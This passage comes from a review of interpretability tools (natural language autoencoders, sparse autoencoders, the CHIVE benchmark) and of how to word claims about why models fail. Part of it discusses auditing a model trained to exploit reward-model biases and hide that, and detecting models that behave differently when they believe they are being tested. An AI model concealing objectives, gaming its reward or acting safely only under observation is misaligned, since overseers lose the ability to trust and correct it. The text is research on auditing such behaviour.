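Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims about its own behaviour, each labelled with the measured outcome. They also trained the larger Qwen3.5-397B on claims from investigations it had run on itself. On new claims, both came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. Without the quality filters, the smaller model scored 0.015 higher than Opus and the larger model scored 0.033 higher.

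The improvement seems to come from learning how the target model tends to behave, rather than from a model drawing on information about its own internal state. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on claims about Llama, each predicted as well as the model the claims were about.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in writing worked less well. These explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so they made strong predictors worse, though they helped weak ones.

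### Models with planted traits

These results contrast with tests in which experimenters train a hidden trait into a model and an auditor has to discover it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues introduced a model trained to do whatever it believes will score highly with the reward model, the system that scores responses during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training texts included documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal this.

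An auditing agent succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Agents with an NLA could succeed even without access to the model's training data. In a typical success, the agent elicited a recipe with chocolate, applied the NLA to the response and found descriptions referring to known reward-model biases. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, but it didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

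Whether the tools helped depended on the set-up. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not improve the success rate, because they had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for reward-model bias itself. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data and failed with one trained on data without the invented documents. An NLA trained at a later layer no longer mentioned reward models. When agents could search only the early training texts, which included the invented documents, they did well by search alone, and the NLA did not improve their results.

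Karvonen and colleagues also say that tools of this kind have clearly helped in *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

They think the contrast arises because planted traits leave out-of-place concepts in the activations. A request for an omelette recipe has nothing to do with reward models, so a description that mentions them stands out. The same method works on a model trained to keep a word secret. An auditor reads the concepts active as the model begins its response and picks out those that don't appear in the conversation. Other research on narrow fine-tuning supports this explanation. Such training leaves a trace in the activations even on the first few words of unrelated text, and adding that trace to the activations makes the model produce text similar to the fine-tuning data.

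Natural errors usually lack this kind of clue. "Min" and "max" are in the prompt, so it is unsurprising to find them in the activations, but it is hard to tell that they matter more than everything else in the script.

The explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of test differ in their tasks as well as in the origin of the behaviour. An auditor has to discover an unknown trait, while CHIVE's predictor is told the behaviour and a candidate cause and only has to judge the candidate. A tool could help with the first task but not the second, even on the same model. Running CHIVE's prediction task on models with planted traits would distinguish the effect of the task from the effect of the behaviour's origin.

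A tool that succeeds on one planted trait may not even succeed on another. *The model organism lottery* (Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that how easily tools can interpret a model with a planted trait depends strongly on how the experimenters trained it. A good result on one model may therefore partly reflect the training method.

### Finding a hypothesis or choosing between several

A defender of these tools could reply that CHIVE tests the wrong skill, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs for generating hypotheses that other methods should then check. In their strongest example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language.

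In one conversation that drew a Russian answer, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The descriptions also referred early to the eventual language in four other conversations, where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The model seemed fixated on what the user's "real" language might be.

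This suggested that some training prompts had been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language. The researchers then found such examples in the training data. Unlike nearly all the diagnoses discussed so far, this one traces a failure to its source. Finding the faulty data strongly supports the diagnosis, though the direct test would be to train the model without those examples and count the language switches.

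Karvonen and colleagues doubt that anyone needed the NLA to think of the diagnosis, though they don't dispute it. For each of the four debugging cases in the NLA paper, they described the behaviour without giving its cause. They then asked two Claude models trained before the paper for their five best hypotheses, ten times each. The table shows how often the NLA paper's cause was the first guess, and how often it was among the first three.

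| Behaviour | Cause in the NLA paper | Opus 4.1: first, top three | Opus 4.5: first, top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Translated prompts paired with untranslated responses | 9, 10 of 10 | 3, 6 of 10 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result without saying so | Had already worked out the answer | 10, 10 of 10 | 10, 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | Chose the rhyme word before writing the line | 2, 8 of 10 | 7, 10 of 10 |
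| Keeps returning to a wrong answer despite correct reasoning | Had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10, 10 of 10 | 6, 10 of 10 |

On this evidence, the causes were fairly easy to guess. But Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and their choice of details may have made guessing easier. A description such as "An English prompt gets a Russian answer" is also a clearer starting point than a single strange transcript, which may be all an engineer has. There were only four cases, although Karvonen and colleagues point out that published examples of debugging with such tools are rare.

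The engineer also has to work out which guess is right, even if a model proposes five causes and the right one is usually among the first three. Karvonen and colleagues see this as a more important skill than generating guesses. They predict, but have not measured, that a frontier model could nearly always produce an approximately correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. If they are right, a tool is most valuable when it narrows the list, and CHIVE found no sign that these three tools do so.

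Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer. They argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than a reply to a question, since asking an activation oracle whether the model represents the user as Russian invites the answer "yes". If a description mentions "Russian" before any cue appears in the prompt, that hypothesis should then rank above the others. Such a description is evidence for choosing between causes, at least where it contains something that the transcript doesn't. Karvonen and colleagues also accept that generating hypotheses has other uses, such as scanning large numbers of transcripts for unusual descriptions.

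### What a prompt edit can't settle

Anyone with access to the model could answer all of CHIVE's questions by making the edit and observing the result. A full investigation, which includes finding the behaviour and testing several causes, cost about $1.90. These questions therefore don't require an activation tool, and Karvonen and colleagues describe the test as a proxy for cases where no such check exists.

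The predictors could also read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. This rule excluded methods such as adding or erasing a concept's direction, which supplied the better causal evidence in earlier sections. All three tools read activations, so the result doesn't extend to methods that trace a model's computation through its weights. The activations might contain the relation between cause and behaviour even though present tools can't find it, or they might not contain it at all. The effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running them, so nobody knows how far above 0.81 a perfect tool could score.

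One of the researchers, apparently Samuel Marks, calls CHIVE a fair test in which the tools could plausibly have helped, and says the result lowered his opinion of their usefulness and reliability. His comments appear in the discussion of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, an August 2026 forum post about the paper.

He suggested they might have helped with a model that chose a television show because of its position in a list. In the paper's version, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when it came first and in 4 of 30 when it came last, though its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's fame. A tool could have flagged "first in the list" as unusually prominent. Another commenter suggested that such choices may reflect only a correlation in the training data, such as lists that start with the best show, and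 involve little processing for a tool to detect.

Marks still thinks the case for activation tools is strongest where behavioural tests are hard to design. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone only because it recognises a safety test. To check this by editing the prompt, researchers would need a realistic scenario in which the model could do serious harm, and such scenarios are hard to build.

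Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs on this problem. They sampled 50 positions from each response and flagged the response if the description of any position indicated that the model believed it was being tested. This method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never expressed such a belief in its output. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions used for comparison, both of which were about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic reduced the number of flags or left it unchanged.

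Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but question whether it is a belief, because a state that tracks artificial wording or benchmark format would respond to the same changes as a belief would. They trace the problem to the training objective. In Anthropic's own account, an explanation is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. A sentence can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it and still be wrong about what the activation does. CHIVE's results fit this argument, since the descriptions usually included the right topics but not what affected what.

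An intervention gives better evidence. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the NLA description, along with the related words. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The line then ended with the new rhyme about half the time. So this internal state does affect the rhyme, but CHIVE's predictors could not change the activations as this experiment did.

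Since CHIVE, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) has extended NLAs to use activations from several layers and positions and to make fewer false claims. One of its new tests is whether an NLA can identify that a hint misled the model. This is close to CHIVE's question, except that the cue is planted. The extensions improved the results, but prolonged training made some auditing scores worse. To overturn CHIVE's finding, an improved NLA would have to help a predictor that already has the transcript, on errors that nobody planted.

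## How should claims about concept-based explanations be worded?

The sentence "Water explains the zebra errors" could describe anything from a difference between two lists of concepts to the result of a controlled experiment. The table distinguishes five claims such a sentence could express, where C is any concept.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it still leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The models differ in C | On new inputs, C is stronger or easier to recover in one model, by more than between two training runs of the same model | Whether C affects any answer |
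| C goes with the failures | The error rate is higher on inputs with C than on comparable inputs without it | Whether C causes the errors or merely accompanies the cause |
| Changing C changes the failure rate | Error counts before and after a change to C alone, and after a control change of similar size | How many of the model's failures involve C |
| C accounts for this share of failures | The same experiment on a representative set of failures, with separate counts of corrected and new errors | What causes the remaining failures, and why training made the model depend on C |
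| This is why the model fails | Which inputs fail, what change prevents the failure, how the model computes the wrong output, and why training produced this | Failures of other kinds |

Evidence for a lower row doesn't always include evidence for the rows above it. An engineer who edits the water out of photographs can show that water changes the failure rate without comparing two models. The share in the fourth row needs a stated denominator, because the earlier example with models A and B gave 75%, 25% or 10% depending on which errors went into the calculation.

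Even the weakest claim, that two models differ in C, depends on the comparison method and the choice of inputs. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that when RDX first aligns two representations, different alignments may fit equally well and lead to different but equally valid explanations. When Pope and colleagues tested each validated hypothesis on topics other than the one that had suggested it, the average AUC on unfinished sentences fell from 0.71 to 0.61 for the model with ten edited facts.

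### Three sentences reworded

Suppose a developer tests classifier A, a ResNet18, on 1,000 photographs of African animals, and it mislabels 150. Of the 100 photographs that show zebras in rivers, it mislabels 40. The sentences on the left overstate three invented results, and those on the right report them accurately.

| Overbroad | Reworded |
|---|---|
| A doesn't understand wet zebras, and B does. | Ten concepts extracted from classifier B's second-to-last layer include stripes on wet animals. On the 1,000 test photographs, a linear regression could not recover this concept from A's second-to-last layer. Nobody has changed the concept in either model, so all 150 of A's errors remain unexplained. |
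| Water makes A mislabel zebras. | In the 100 test photographs of zebras in rivers, replacing the water with grass corrected 30 of A's 40 errors and caused no new ones. Replacing it with different water corrected none. The developer tested no other concept, and editing pixels doesn't show which layer is involved. Of A's 150 errors, 120 remain. |
| Twenty concepts explain 97% of A's behaviour. | When activations rebuilt from 20 extracted concepts replace those of A's second-to-last layer, A gives the same label to 970 of the 1,000 test photographs. It repeats 125 of its 150 mistakes. The other 25 depend on something that the concepts leave out, and the test doesn't show what caused any of the 150. |

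The longer versions include the model, the layer, the photographs, the concepts considered, what the developer changed and how many failures remain. They also include a note when any of these is missing. Without the note that nobody has changed the concept, for example, a reader could easily mistake the first result for a tested cause.

A title or summary has no room for all of this, so the verb and the count matter most there. "Replacing water with grass corrected 30 of 150 errors" is slightly longer than the overbroad sentence but much harder to misread.

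### What readers add to an explanation

A true sentence can still mislead readers if they fill in what it leaves out incorrectly. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) use psychological research on how people explain behaviour to predict when this will happen, in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall. Debris on the camera had made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, so the car was driving too fast when a bump it could not detect threw it off the road.

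People understand such a story through four components: how the software represented the sign, what caused that representation (the sign and the debris), what else contributed (the bump), and what would have happened otherwise, for example with a clean camera. If an explanation omits a component, people may guess it.

By this analysis, a TCAV score supplies only the representation. Suppose a classifier labels a cat a carnivore and the explanation is "whiskers". A reader will probably assume that the cat's whiskers activated the concept, but long blades of grass behind the cat could have done so. That reader would then be surprised when the classifier labels a rabbit in long grass a carnivore. The score also omits the contrast. Someone who reads "striped fur" may think of striped as opposed to plain fur, when the model is distinguishing striped from dotted fur. Methods that erase a concept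 and check whether the answer changes supply a contrast, but they don't show what in the picture activated the concept.

The reworded claim about water leaves readers less to guess, because the developer changed the picture itself and named the replacement. "Replacing the water with grass" is better than "removing the water", since replacing it with sand or snow might have given a different result.

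Jacovi and colleagues reason about an imagined reader and don't measure how often people make these mistakes. But they cite a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which both computer-science students and people without that training attributed human-like thinking to AI systems. The effect was stronger when the explanation was in ordinary language, which is a good reason to avoid "understands" in a claim about a classifier.

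By their standard, an explanation succeeds if further observations of the model don't contradict what the reader has come to expect, even if the explanation isn't strictly correct. This is too lenient for a diagnosis unless the observations include cases where rival causes would produce different results. If every zebra in the water is also far from the camera, a reader who wrongly blames the water for the model's errors will never see a contradiction.

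### How a failure could have come about, and how it did

Philosophers distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe a way something could have come about, from how-actually explanations, which describe the way it did. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, introduces the difference with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. The model has two kinds of coin on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated.

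The model shows that segregation could arise from mild individual preferences, without institutional racism. It doesn't show that any real city became segregated this way. Establishing that takes evidence about how people choose where to live, and researchers collected some only years later. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty. She argues that it limits what people can learn about the world from a neural network more than the network's opacity does.

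Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, apply the distinction to explanation methods, including TCAV. Suppose a network predicts a disease accurately from scans, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on the concept "enlarged heart". These results do not establish that an enlarged heart is part of how the disease develops. Accuracy measures how well the network's predictions match what happened to the patients, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the network. Even if both were perfect, the network might not reach its answer in the way the disease develops. Oh and Jin add that even a how-possibly claim needs some outside support, such as existing theory or a possible experiment, because the network's reliance on the concept could be an accident of the training data.

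Their argument concerns claims about the world. When the question is why a model fails, the model is what needs explaining, so a faithful account of it is at least about the right object. But the distinction still matters, because Abid and colleagues' concept scores for the zebra describe only one way the error could have arisen. Likewise, "the training set has too few zebras in rivers" remains a how-possibly explanation until someone counts those images and retrains the model with more of them.

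### Should the developer collect more images?

The developer of classifier A has to decide whether to collect 500 more training photographs of zebras in rivers. So far, the only evidence that water is the problem comes from a concept comparison. People who disagree about what counts as an adequate explanation would give different advice.

One view is that a hypothesis is good enough if a developer can act on it. Pragmatist philosophy gives this view some support. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) summarises the pragmatist position that an explanation answers a particular question in a particular context, so no explanation is ideal in every context. Pope and colleagues take a modest version of this view when they recommend using their hypotheses to decide which follow-up tests to run first.

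Whether to test before collecting the photographs depends partly on cost. Suppose the photographs cost €5,000 and are useless if water isn't the cause, and an editing experiment costs €500 and always gives the right answer. If the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that water is the cause, testing first costs €500 plus 60% of €5,000, or €3,500 on average. Above 90% confidence, it is cheaper to collect the photographs without testing.

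This calculation is probably too pessimistic about collecting photographs. Photographs like the ones A gets wrong will contain the real cause, whether that is the water, the distance or the hidden legs, so they may help even if the hypothesis is wrong. But a developer who thinks the water is the cause might choose close, well-lit photographs of zebras standing in shallow rivers, and those could leave out the real cause.

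Others call something a cause only after an intervention. In the best-known account, by the philosopher James Woodward, X causes Y if, roughly, some intervention on X would change Y and would affect Y only through X. A causal explanation then describes what would have happened if things had been different. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers apply this to mechanisms by altering one part at a time to learn what it contributes.

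Replacing the water with grass and counting the errors, as this view recommends, would test whether water affects A's answers. But the developer is deciding whether to change the training set, which is a different intervention, and a pilot would test that directly. The developer could retrain A with 100 extra photographs of zebras in rivers and, separately, with 100 extra photographs of zebras elsewhere, using several random seeds for each, and compare the errors on new river photographs. If both versions improve equally, the extra zebras helped regardless of whether they were in rivers.

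Some research on the internal workings of models sets a stricter standard. *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports that recent work reserves the term "mechanistic" for explanations that give a complete causal pathway from inputs to outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable, and uses its definition to distinguish mechanistic interpretability from concept-based interpretability. The developer would need a complete pathway to claim "this is why the model fails", but doesn't need one to choose photographs. The pathway also would not reveal which gap in the training data produced it.

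Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers should formally define what a correct explanation would be before they build a method or draw conclusions from it. They illustrate what can go wrong otherwise with suppressor variables, which improve a model's predictions without being related to the right answer themselves.

The following invented numbers have the same structure as one of their examples. Glare is equally common in photographs of zebras and antelopes, but it lowers the model's stripe reading. The model adds the two numbers and outputs "zebra" if the sum is positive.

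| Photograph | Glare | Stripe reading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, no glare | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zebra, glare | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Antelope, no glare | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Antelope, glare | 3 | −4 | −1 |

The model uses glare only to correct the stripe reading, and it classifies every photograph correctly. Yet a concept direction that measured glare alone would have a TCAV score of 1.0, because the sum rises with the glare number in every photograph. A deletion test would also make glare look important, since setting the glare number to zero changes the model's answer for the second zebra to antelope. Real glare changes both the stripe and glare numbers but leaves their sum the same. A developer who took the score as a warning and retrained A only on photographs without glare would remove the examples it needs to learn the correction.

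Haufe and colleagues' results are for methods that score input features, such as age or single pixels. They state that concept-based explanations share the same limitations, and the glare example suggests how. They propose that developers start with what a method's users need to know, turn this into a formal problem, and check the solution mathematically and on data where the right explanation is known.

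They suggest, as one criterion, that a method should call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the right answer. They consider this necessary for diagnosing models, among other purposes, but it seems the wrong test for the developer's question. If A overcorrected for glare, glare would cause errors even though it is equally common in photographs of both animals. A better criterion here would be whether adding training photographs with the named concept reduces errors on new photographs by some stated amount. This fits their expectation that different uses will need different criteria.

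Formal explainable AI, a separate tradition, offers rigorous definitions and guarantees. But *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) acknowledges that its methods don't scale to some models and can produce explanations that people find hard to relate to.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can interpret instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A concept bottleneck model could help choose the photographs. If it fails to detect "stripes" correctly in river scenes, the developer needs photographs of striped animals of any species in water. If it detects the concepts correctly but gives water too much weight, the developer needs photographs of zebras in rivers. But these findings would apply to the new model, which may make different mistakes from model A, as the bottleneck models in Konforti and colleagues'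 tests did.

Haufe and colleagues also dispute that simple models can be interpreted on their own. The glare model only adds two inputs, but anyone who doesn't know that glare lowers the stripe reading will misunderstand it.

These views conflict less over what the developer should do than over what the developer may write afterwards. If river photographs are cheap to collect, it is reasonable to collect them on the basis of a hypothesis. If training on them then reduces A's errors more than training on other zebra photographs does, the developer can claim that training on river photographs reduced the errors. The claim that water caused the errors would still need its own test.

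### The legal duty to explain

European Union law requires explanations for a different purpose, which is to let people understand and contest decisions about themselves. Under the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), the duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It covers decisions based on the output of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't mention concepts or the model's internal computation, so a bank that listed concept scores without describing how its staff used the output would leave out part of the required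 explanation. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 for the obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems, which the National Law Review reports were previously due on 2 August 2026. This postponement doesn't by itself settle when the right to an explanation begins, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main requirements for such systems and contains no date of its own. Anyone relying on the right before December 2027 would need to check Article 113, which sets the Act's application dates.
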